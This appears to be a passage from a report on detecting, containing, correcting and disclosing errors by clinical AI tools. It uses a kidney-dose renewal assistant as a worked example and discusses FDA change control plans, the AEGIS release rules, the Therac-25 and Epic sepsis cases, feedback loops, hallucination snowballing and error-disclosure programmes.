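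Ordinary software can also compare every renewal with the patient's next kidney test, which takes almost none of the doctor's time. If 30% of the patients with unsafe renewals have a blood test within a month, this comparison would flag about six unsafe renewals every ten weeks, compared with about one from the random audit. However, some of these patients will have taken the wrong dose for weeks before the test, and the comparison will miss the other 70%. A poor result may also reflect a decline that began after the renewal, so a doctor has to check whether the assistant was wrong. The random audit is the best of the three methods for estimating how often the assistant makes errors, because it doesn't depend on guessing who is at risk or on who happens to have a test.

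Clinicians who use the software can also report errors. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind Hyperscribe, an AI agent that works inside the patient record, uses live feedback from clinicians to find failures. This feedback is useful for errors that a clinician can see, but it won't reveal a mistaken renewal that looks normal.

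### Containing the error

Suppose that in week ten the auditing doctor finds an unsafe renewal for a woman whose record contains a normal kidney test from two months ago. The record also contains a letter from another hospital with a newer and much worse result. The letter is a scan that the assistant can't read, so the request passed the kidney check. The doctor phones her and changes the dose. Everything after that depends on other people, and on information that the hospital or developer must already have stored:

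| Step | Who acts | What they need to have stored beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Auditing doctor, pharmacist or patient | The draft and the documents behind it |
| Containment | A named person who can suspend the assistant | A working copy of the earlier version and a list of changes since |
| Finding other patients | The hospital's data team and a doctor | For each request, the software version and which documents the assistant could and couldn't read |
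| Amending the record | Records staff and the pharmacy | Everywhere the prescription went |
| Informing patients | The doctor responsible for their care | Current contact details and how many tablets each patient has left |
| Repairing the model | The developer | The exact input that led to the error |
| Testing the repair | The developer and the hospital | Old requests with known correct answers |

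The hospital could contain the error by switching the assistant off, but doctors would then have to handle all 1,000 requests a week. It could also return to an earlier version (a *rollback*), which works well if an update caused the error. If no version could read scanned letters, a rollback won't fix the error and may bring back others that later versions had fixed. The hospital would do better here to use a narrower rule and send a doctor every request from a patient with a scanned letter newer than the last kidney test. If there are eight such requests a week, including the two unsafe ones, they would take about 40 minutes of a doctor's time.

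A rollback also needs preparation. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for software that coordinates care, tracks versions of safety rules and care pathways separately, logs changes and allows earlier versions to be restored. But if an assistant is built on another company's language model and that company has withdrawn the old model, restoring the hospital's own rules won't restore the assistant's old behaviour.

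Someone also needs the authority to act. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, who thinks hospitals should decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes between overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding it is safe to restart. The doctor who finds the error may be the right person to override one renewal, but probably can't judge whether the repaired software is ready to be used again. The article suggests drills to test whether the arrangements work.

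### Finding the other patients

The assistant has approved about 9,330 requests without a review since the audit began. If its log lists the documents it couldn't read, the data team can pick out the 80 requests with an unread newer letter. A doctor can check those 80 in under seven hours, at five minutes each. Checking all 9,330 would take nearly 780 hours, so without the log the hospital might not check them at all.

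The search should go back to the day the hospital began using the assistant, because the error probably began before the audit. It will find only patients whose renewals went wrong for the same reason. If scanned letters explain only half of the 20 unsafe renewals, the search will miss ten patients who are still taking an unsafe dose, and the hospital may wrongly believe it has dealt with the problem.

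### Correcting the record and telling patients

The woman's old dose will be in several places. The pharmacy may dispense it again next month, it may have been copied into a referral letter, and the assistant may read it when she next asks for tablets. If staff correct only the hospital's own entry, one of the copies could cause the same error again or end up in the data used to train a later model. Staff can correct every copy only if they know where the copies went. They should also mark the old entry as wrong instead of deleting it, because a doctor who sees her next month may need to know what she was taking.

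Phoning the 20 patients is clearly right, since they need a different dose. Other cases are less clear. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers of AI devices consider whether they will run past patients' data through an updated model and make the new results available, and whether they have a plan to tell people when the difference matters clinically. Neither step is required.

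Rerunning old cases could do a lot of good. Suppose an updated image reader rechecks 10,000 old scans and finds 6 cancers that the earlier version missed, but also wrongly flags another 200 scans. Writing to all 206 patients would frighten many healthy people, so a radiologist should look at the flagged scans first. Somebody has to pay for that review, and the manufacturer may have little reason to volunteer.

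### Reporting errors to other hospitals and regulators

Other hospitals with the same assistant probably have unread letters too, so a report of the error should reach them and the developer. In the United States, device manufacturers must report serious problems to the FDA, which keeps the reports in its MAUDE database. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians and patients. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation also requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* predicts that reporting through EUDAMED, the EU's device database, will become mandatory once its incident module is running.

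Few reports come from the people who see the errors. According to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*, health-care facilities submit about 0.5% of the reports in MAUDE and voluntary reporters about 0.7%. Almost all the rest come from manufacturers, who may never hear about an error that a doctor corrects without reporting. Medical institutions in Israel submit 3.3% to 8.6% of reports there, so the American share could probably be higher.

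The counts for AI devices also look too low. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events in FDA reports: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. All came from 36 devices, or 5.2% of those studied. The other 95% probably made some errors worth reporting too. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices with learned models, 16% of which described actual harm, but warns that such reports can't give a reliable rate of harm.

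Recalls provide a further check on the reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) had a recall. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found no report in either source for 22 of the 43, so public reports gave no visible warning for about half of the recalled devices. Some manufacturers may have found the fault themselves before it hurt anyone, and a search by device name can miss reports.

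Incident reports are also poorly suited to capturing drift. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 adverse events in MAUDE, which found that a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event. It may be impossible to identify any one patient harmed by the drift. Researchers can even struggle to find out which devices use AI. A study described by Newsbeast, a Greek news site, found 386 AI products among 1,546 software entries in EUDAMED, but only 28 of them could be identified as AI from the database itself.

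In August 2026, ECRI extended its confidential reporting network to collect reports of AI errors and near misses directly from hospitals, according to Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*. The network accepts reports on clinical AI in general as well as on AI medical devices, so it could take a report about the renewal assistant. In ECRI's survey of 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety and compliance, 31% had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Reporting is voluntary, however, and the pressures that keep hospitals from reporting elsewhere may apply here too.

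Under a contract with the FDA, ECRI will measure how devices perform instead of waiting for complaints. It will analyse 12 months of data from a group of hospitals, publish the results in an online tool and test some devices in its own laboratory. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after that, the full results can't appear before spring 2028. The project covers AI-enabled medical devices, so it will probably leave out most language-model assistants.

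### Change control plans

The developer now has to repair the assistant. For an authorised medical device, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the FDA. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely effects (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The FDA published guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review.

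The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test and a pass mark set beforehand. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its model on more data of the same kind, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The plan should specify whether updates happen automatically and whether every hospital gets the same one. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers explain how they will track adverse events for each update and how users will see which version produced an output. Without this information, it is hard to tell whether an update caused an error.

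The plan is binding once the FDA has authorised it. If a manufacturer can't follow it, for example because the retrained model fails its pass mark, releasing the change anyway would generally make the device illegal to sell.

This system makes foreseen repairs faster. Reading scanned letters might qualify as a new type of input if the manufacturer had included it in the plan. Otherwise the repair would probably need a new submission, so the most surprising errors could take longest to fix. The delay is reasonable because nobody has assessed the side effects of an unplanned repair, and the hospital can contain the error while it waits. The larger gap is that the FDA had authorised no device based on a language model by September 2026, so a hospital that wants a change control plan for its renewal assistant has to negotiate one in its contract with the developer.

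The EU has no direct equivalent. The AI Act lets providers avoid a new conformity assessment for changes they documented in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues point out that the Medical Devices Regulation still applies and that it's unclear which changes count as substantial. The Medical Devices Regulation also requires manufacturers to have a written plan and a system for monitoring devices after release, in proportion to their risk, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026).

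### How AEGIS decides on a new version

Neither American nor European rules set numerical thresholds for when a manufacturer should release, reject or withdraw a model. To fill this gap, researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and their colleagues built AEGIS, software that applies preset rules each time a developer retrains a model. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. AEGIS tests the new version on a fixed set of cases that the developer never uses for training, and compares the latest batch of patients with earlier ones.

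Afdideh and colleagues tried it on a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The main measure was sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flags. AEGIS goes through four possible decisions in order and stops at the first that applies:

| Decision on the new version | Main conditions in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723 |
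| Conditional approval | The drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve | None of the above |

The drift score seems to be the share of 34 measurements, such as temperature, whose distribution has changed significantly. Under conditional approval, the developer can release the new version but has to monitor it more closely.

A separate alarm goes off if the version hospitals already use performs badly on the newest patients or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. An alarm means that the current version may be failing. If the decision is "approve", a replacement is ready. "Reject" with an alarm is the worst combination because there is no acceptable replacement.

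The sepsis test had 11 rounds. The first six used data from one hospital, and AEGIS approved every version. The researchers then introduced problems to trigger the other decisions. Data from a second hospital produced a drift score of 0.41 and a conditional approval. Contaminated training data lowered sensitivity to 0.702, which led to a clinical review. After the researchers corrupted 25,000 training records, sensitivity fell to 0.428, and AEGIS rejected the new version and raised the alarm. The test shows that the rules work as written, but not that they would catch problems the researchers had not planned.

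In the round after the clinical review, the researchers distorted the data of 100 patients. The new version's sensitivity was 0.697, slightly worse than the 0.702 that had just led to a review, yet AEGIS approved it and raised the alarm. The simpler rules, which had no separate alarm, would have sent it to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues argue that a risk to the current version strengthens the case for releasing the new one. That can be true, but a hospital would probably want a clinician to look at this case in particular. There also seems to be a gap between the thresholds, because a drift score of 0.80 is too high for conditional approval and too low for the alarm.

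The researchers also tested the drift score on naturally occurring differences between the two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, the score was always higher for the second hospital than for the first, but it never reached the 0.30 threshold. It reached the threshold in 11% of batches of 200 and in all batches of 500. None of the 100 same-hospital batches at each size caused a false alarm, although by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The renewal assistant handles enough requests to fill a batch of 500 in half a week, but a single drug with 20 requests a week would take 25 weeks.

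The score also measures only changes in the patients' data. It could stay low if bacteria became resistant to an antibiotic, because the patients may look the same as before. It wouldn't detect the unread letters either, because their contents never reach the model.

### When a repair breaks something else

Developers sometimes hesitate to fix a known error because the fix may cause new ones. The second test of AEGIS gives this worry some support. Researchers scored a model from 0 to 1 on how well its outlines of brain tumours on scans overlapped with the correct outlines. They retrained it 12 times, using more scans each time. Its score on the same test cases rose to 0.742 in the seventh round, then fell to between 0.698 and 0.723 in the next five. AEGIS rejected all five of those versions because they performed worse than the released version.

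All five scored above the minimum of 0.676, so a developer who checked only the minimum would have released every one. Allowing a small loss from the last release can also let performance decline over several versions. The researchers found that if AEGIS had tolerated a loss slightly above 0.019, it would have approved the eighth version and then the next four, for a total loss of 0.044, because each approval would have lowered the standard for the next version. A developer should therefore compare each version with a fixed standard as well as with the last release.

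Rejecting them may not have been right for every patient, though. The rejected versions scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on the new batches that have results, compared with 0.89 for the seventh version on its own batch. The batches contained different patients, so this isn't a fair comparison, but the rejected versions may have been better for newer patients and worse for older ones. An average score isn't enough to judge whether that trade-off is acceptable. The individual scores also varied widely, so some of the decline on the fixed cases could be due to chance.

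Suppose the developer repairs the renewal assistant by adding software that turns scanned letters into text. This could prevent the two unsafe renewals that occur each week, but the software might also read "38" as "88", or mistake an old letter for a new one because someone scanned it yesterday. The repair does more harm than good if it creates more than two unsafe renewals per 1,000 requests. To be fairly sure that the rate is lower, the developer would need to test about 1,500 requests that the old version handled correctly (by the rule of three) and find no new unsafe renewals.

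Checking 1,500 drafts by hand would take 125 hours at five minutes each. But the developer can run the old and repaired versions on the same requests and have a doctor check only the drafts that differ. If 60 differ, this takes five hours. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so some of these differences will have nothing to do with the repair. Running each version several times helps to show which differences the repair caused.

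The test should include both the requests that revealed the error and unrelated cases. The Hyperscribe team tests every proposed change on its full set of benchmark cases before release. Under *ClinGuard*, an update also goes through *shadow mode*, in which the new version processes live requests but its output doesn't affect care. This can reveal problems that old cases don't contain, such as a new letter format from a neighbouring hospital.

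Some repairs don't involve the model. Among the recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, 11 had reports of software faults and 10 had reports of wrong output. If doctors misread a warning, retraining the model could add new errors without fixing the original problem.

The risk of a bad repair therefore justifies careful testing, but not leaving the error alone. If the hospital did nothing else during a month of testing, about eight more unsafe renewals would go through. With the temporary rule for scanned letters, a doctor can catch them in under three hours of extra work that month. The choice is much harder when an error could affect every patient and no narrow rule can contain it, as when AEGIS rejects a new version and raises an alarm about the old one. The hospital then has to decide whether patients are safer with a faulty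 tool or with none, which depends on how well its staff can still do the work without it.

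## Does denying error entrench it?

Correction begins only when someone accepts that there was an error. If a developer insists that its product can't have been at fault, doctors may still treat the injured patient, but nobody looks for the cause and the next patient faces the same danger. Errors can also persist without anyone denying them, such as when a wrong entry in a record goes into the training data for a later model.

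### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-documented case of denial involves the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine with no learned model, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

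The Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, had independent hardware that stopped a dangerous beam whatever the software did. In the Therac-25, AECL left much of this protection to the software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

The first overdose was in Marietta, Georgia. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. Seven weeks later, the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, injured a second patient. AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the position of a turntable. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that this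 made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least 100,000. But AECL admitted in its report to the FDA that it could only suspect the cause.

If the machines had been causing two overdoses a year, an improvement of that size would have meant one every 50,000 years. The next overdose came about three months after the change, in Yakima, Washington, where a patient developed striped burns on her hip. The hospital wrote to AECL. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The staff looked for other causes and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed it was an overdose because of the claimed safety improvement.

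That statement is the strongest evidence that denial entrenched the error, because it comes from a user who explains why he stopped suspecting the machine. The next case had worse consequences. On 21 March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, who should have received 180 rads probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the fault. One reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says AECL told him it knew of no other overdoses. The engineers suggested that an electrical problem was the cause, but an independent firm ruled that out. The hospital resumed using the machine on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient, who died within three weeks. The first Tyler patient died that summer.

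Hager and the machine's operator then found the cause themselves. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray treatment and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. If she finished editing within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software registered only part of the change. The turntable moved to the electron position, but other settings stayed on X-rays, which need a far stronger beam. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be.

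It is less certain that a more open company would have found the error sooner. The error was hard to trigger, and AECL did send people to look for it. But if AECL had told the Tyler hospital about the earlier injuries, Hager would have had a good reason to keep the machine switched off, and the second Tyler patient might have lived. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents, so little is known about how AECL developed and tested the software.

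Admitting the error didn't end the accidents either. In its first letter to hospitals after the Tyler overdoses, AECL told them to disable the key that moved the cursor up but didn't describe the defect or the danger, so the FDA made it write again. In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima. AECL's quality manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented it, but nobody had installed them yet.

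The Therac-20 contained the same editing error as the Therac-25. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the error blew fuses whenever new students used the machine, but the hardware kept the beam off. This worked even though nobody knew about the error, which is a good reason to put a separate check on any software that could seriously hurt someone.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that the pattern is common. In 30 years of investigating software-related accidents and reading reports of them, she found that someone had always used a risk estimate to show that the accident couldn't happen. Engineers and managers often still believed the estimate after the accident. Because she looked only at accidents, we can't tell from her experience how often such estimates are right.

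### The Epic sepsis model

AECL told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. A dispute over a published accuracy figure is harder to judge, because both sides may have calculated correctly. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, offers a model that warns clinicians when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic developed and tested the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) describes their study as the first independent validation.

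The researchers measured the area under the curve, the chance that Epic's sepsis model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the researchers found 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation and related reports. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and missed about 1,700. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients with sepsis, so it raised roughly 7,000 alerts to find about 840 cases.

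Epic disputed the findings and said the researchers had not done the tuning it expects before a hospital uses the model. This is a weak defence if tuning means choosing a different threshold. The hospital's threshold was within the range Epic suggested, and changing it would alter the balance between missed cases and false alarms but not the area under the curve. Retraining the model on the hospital's own patients could have increased that area.

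One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, offered a better defence of Epic. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis. Epic and the researchers had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Singh considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful. The definition affects whether an alert counts as early. Suppose a doctor recognises sepsis at 2 p.m. and the alert appears at 3 p.m. If the study dates the onset to 4 p.m., the alert counts as an early warning, although the doctor already knew about the sepsis.

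The model's performance also differs between hospitals. A later multicentre study found that it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Both the developer's figure and Michigan's could therefore be accurate for the patients each had studied, but a third hospital would be mistaken to rely on either without testing the model on its own patients. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021), in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, also stress the importance of external validation.

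In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data before use. The report came 16 months after the Michigan study appeared and about three years after the study's last patient left hospital. The case shows that hospitals relied on a figure that didn't hold in at least one of them, but it doesn't establish that Epic's defence delayed the revision, or that any patient was harmed, since clinicians could recognise sepsis without the alert.

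### Errors that become training data

A model's wrong diagnosis can persist in the next version if the developer trains that version on the hospital's records. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites two papers by George Adam and colleagues on this problem in health care. The first, from 2020, examines how models and future data can affect each other until the model gets worse. The second, from 2022, examines how updating a model already in use can amplify errors.

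Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients develop kidney disease each year. The first model finds 80 of them, and doctors find half of the other 20. The record therefore shows 90 cases and lists ten sick patients as healthy. The developer trains the next version on that record. For simplicity, assume each version finds 80% as many cases as its training data contain, and doctors always find half of what it misses.

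| Version | Cases the model finds | Cases doctors add | Cases in the record | Share of recorded cases found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 89% |
| 2 | 72 | 14 | 86 | 84% |
| 3 | 69 | 16 | 84 | 82% |

The decline levels off at about 67 cases because doctors keep adding new ones. But the last column is misleading, because a developer who tests version 3 against the record will conclude that it finds 82% of cases when it actually finds 69%.

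The loop becomes much worse if doctors stop looking for the cases the model misses. If they find none of them, the three versions of the model find 80, 64 and 51 cases. The record then contains only the cases the model found, so every version appears to find 100% of cases. If doctors instead find 90% of the missed cases, the model never finds fewer than 78. The strength of the loop therefore depends heavily on the amount of automation bias, which a developer can't measure from the record alone.

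Experimental evidence supports part of this, though it does not come from patients. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image classifier retrained 90 times as its training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images, with the model itself labelling some of the new images. Its bias towards labelling images as dogs increased, and increased faster when the model supplied 80% of the new labels than when it supplied 50%. Overall accuracy still rose because there was more data, by 1.6% in the 80% case and 2.4% in the 50% case. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would have approved each update while one kind of error became more common.

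A model that learns from its own labels doesn't inevitably entrench its errors. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) tested such models, including a version that tries to correct the errors first, and found that they often improved with little risk. It concludes that developers should let models update themselves where conditions allow. In clinical settings, that probably depends on whether an independent result, such as a later laboratory test, can correct the label. The hospital could also mark which record entries came from the model, so that the developer can exclude or check them before training.

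### Language models that build on their own mistakes

A language model can repeat this process within a single answer. It produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, including any mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. It wrongly answered no and gave the factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685. When they asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered no.

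Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three topics: prime numbers, US senators, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT got about 40% right and GPT-4 about 17%. Both almost always answered yes or no before explaining. The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, about the false claims in its explanations. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of these errors therefore didn't come from missing knowledge.

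The test was built to produce such errors by making the models answer before working through the question. The 87% may also be too high. The correct reply to the follow-up questions was nearly always "no", so a model that tended to say no would have scored well without recognising any errors.

Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced their errors. They then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But when GPT-4 reached a wrong answer, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time. Many newer models reason before they answer, which should prevent them from answering yes or no too early, but an early mistake in the reasoning can still affect what follows.

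Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long factual answers from 11 newer open models. He claims that larger models are less reliable because their answers deteriorate faster. In one test, the smallest model's share of unsupported claims rose by 14% between the start and end of an answer, from 63% to about 72%. The share for one of the largest models rose by 153%, from 11% to about 28%, so it deteriorated faster but was still far more accurate throughout.

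Chakrabarti's more useful result is that an unsupported claim was more likely to follow another unsupported claim than a supported one. An 8-billion-parameter model made an unsupported claim about 29% of the time after a supported claim and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 74% and 80%. Some of this clustering may occur because a few topics are harder than others, although Chakrabarti tried to limit this effect by using only answers that contained both kinds of claim.

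He also tested the cause directly by using a stronger model to adjust word choices at risky points in the answer. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims that would have followed. He kept the average disagreement between the two models constant, but the stronger model could still have helped by supplying knowledge. The study is a single-author preprint, and its largest model had 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial models of 2026 behave.

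Chakrabarti tested a common uncertainty measure, which compares the meanings of several answers to the same question. Measured uncertainty was about 30% lower for errors that followed another error than for the first error in a series. A system that stops when its confidence is low would therefore be more likely to miss later errors in a series.

None of these experiments used patients' records, but the same thing could plausibly happen in clinical summaries. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) says that a false premise in the prompt can also strengthen later errors, so a wrong diagnosis in an old letter might be enough to start this. A developer could ask the model to list the findings before it names a diagnosis. The developer could also have each claim checked in a new session that contains the patient's record but not the draft, since Zhang and colleagues found that models often recognise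 their errors that way.

### McIntyre and Popper's argument

In December 1983, before any of these accidents, the physician Neil McIntyre and the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The critical attitude in medicine* that medicine had the wrong attitude to error. They traced the problem to the idea of the doctor as an authority. People expect an authority to know the subject and not to make mistakes. A doctor who makes one can either lose that status or hide the mistake, and colleagues may help to hide it.

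They consider this ideal impossible to meet. No one person can master all of medical knowledge, and even well-tested theories can contain errors. Doctors should still try to avoid mistakes, but they also have a duty to look for them, record them and find out why they happened. Because people are bad at seeing their own mistakes, they need colleagues to criticise them, and the criticism should be specific enough to learn from.

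The argument depends on Popper's view that a theory can pass many tests and still be false, but one clear failure can refute it. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first accident there. By the rule of three, 500 treatments without an overdose are compatible with an overdose rate as high as 0.6%. A single overdose was enough to disprove the claim that the machine couldn't cause one.

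McIntyre and Popper make an ethical case and don't measure the results of following it. Their advice also works better for some errors than for others. When two diseases produce the same findings, a doctor who diagnoses the more likely one will sometimes be wrong without having reasoned badly. Studying those cases might reveal a new test that separates the diseases, or it might take a lot of time and reveal nothing. A hospital should probably concentrate on errors where the necessary information was available, such as a kidney result in a letter that the software couldn't read.

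### Disclosure at the University of Michigan

Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has looked for medical errors, told patients about them and offered compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, by Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, compared its claims before and after the change, from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, contrary to the usual objection that openness invites lawsuits. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years. Spending on legal defence fell by 61%, according to Claims Journal's *Full Disclosure of Medical Errors Lowers Liability Costs, Study Finds* (2010).

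The programme clearly didn't cause a surge in lawsuits, but it may not have caused the whole decrease. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years. If the health system's claim rate would have fallen by 20% anyway, to about 5.6, the programme would account for only 1.1 points of the 2.5-point decrease. Kachalia himself said a combination of factors might explain the results. The health system also employed its own doctors and insured itself, so it could make an offer without persuading an outside insurer.

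A comparison group helps to separate the programme's effect from the general trend. The Hospitalist reports that Michigan's costs and resolution times compared well with those of 20 physician insurers, and that a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, had also succeeded with a similar programme. This is better evidence than the Michigan figures alone, but hospitals that choose to disclose errors may differ from others in many ways.

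Another before-and-after study covered 650,855 gastroenterology encounters, 63.3% of them after a disclosure programme began. Claims fell from 38 before the programme to 28 afterwards, according to Medical Economics' *Medical error disclosure program cuts costs, claims*. That is a decrease from about 16 claims per 100,000 encounters to about 7. The average time to settle a claim fell from 1,000 days to 460, and the average cost from $167,309 to $81,107. Some of these decreases could be due to timing, because patients treated recently have had less time to make a claim, and the slowest and most expensive of their claims may still be unresolved.

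These studies measure what openness costs a hospital. They don't measure whether it prevents later errors, and a hospital could apologise and pay promptly while repeating the same mistake. Michigan also introduced several changes at once, so its costs may have fallen more because of the compensation or the faster investigations than because of the admissions. Doctors and nurses made most of the errors, whereas a software company that sells to hundreds of hospitals would have to consider claims from all of them when it admitted a fault at one.

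### Reasons to stay silent

Doctors and companies can have sensible reasons for saying little about errors. An admission may become evidence in court, so lawyers often advise against one. McNeill and Walton (2002), in *Medical harm and the consequences of error for doctors*, describe an apparent conflict between not punishing errors and holding someone accountable for the harm. Injured patients are entitled to an explanation and perhaps to compensation, and a system that protected every admission could deny them both.

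Silence is most tempting when nobody is likely to discover the error. Suppose admitting an error costs $A$, while hiding it costs $H$ if someone finds out, which happens with probability $d$. For a company that considers only money, silence is cheaper when

$$dH < A$$

If admitting an error costs $80,000 and a discovered cover-up costs $400,000, covering it up costs less on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Many clinical AI errors give no visible sign, so the chance may often be lower than that. People seem to respond to this incentive. Bioethics Today's *Another Huge Medical Errors Study* describes a survey in which physicians who thought others would notice a mistake were more willing to disclose it.

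Secrecy can also make a claim harder to prove. In one of the Therac-25 lawsuits, none of the AECL employees questioned by lawyers could describe the education or experience of the programmer who wrote the software, and the parties settled before he testified. AECL also refused to show users the source code. A learned model could be even harder to examine, because a patient's lawyer might need the exact version, its input on the day and an expert who can test it. But a developer that has kept no record of its testing may also struggle to prove that the product was safe.

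Admitting errors can hurt patients if it leads people to abandon a useful tool. In experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people could earn money by relying on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. In the earlier example, the renewal assistant cuts unsafe renewals from 10 a week to 6. A hospital that dropped it after one widely reported error would expose patients to four more unsafe renewals a week.

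This is a good argument against publicising single errors without context, but a weak one for hiding them, because staff will see some of them anyway. A doctor who thinks the assistant is infallible may lose more confidence after the first error than one who expected errors. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. In medicine, such adjustments could do harm, because doctors sometimes replace correct output with their own mistakes.

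### Making admission cheaper

A hospital or regulator can make denial less attractive by making discovery more likely or admission less damaging. Comparing each renewal with the patient's next kidney test, as suggested earlier, would raise the chance of discovery to about 30%, and silence would no longer be the better option. Logging each draft and the documents behind it also makes discovery more likely. Leveson and Turner recommend building audit trails into software from the start, which AECL had not done. When hospitals asked for a printed record to help diagnose faults, AECL replied that the computer didn't have enough memory.

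Legal protection for error reports makes it less risky to admit a mistake. Under a 2005 US law, analyses that hospitals send to designated patient safety organisations can't be used in most lawsuits. The law doesn't protect the medical record itself, so a patient can still find out which drug and dose she received. Similar rules for AI errors could protect the discussion of why the assistant failed, but not the fact that it failed. Without that distinction, protected reporting could become another way to hide errors from patients.

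An early offer of compensation makes the cost of an error more predictable. Patient Safety Learning's *Responding to medical errors* (2024) describes programmes that combine quick detection, an apology, an investigation and changes to prevent the same harm. For clinical AI, the hospital and developer would need to agree beforehand who pays. If the contract leaves this open, each has a reason to wait for the other to admit fault.

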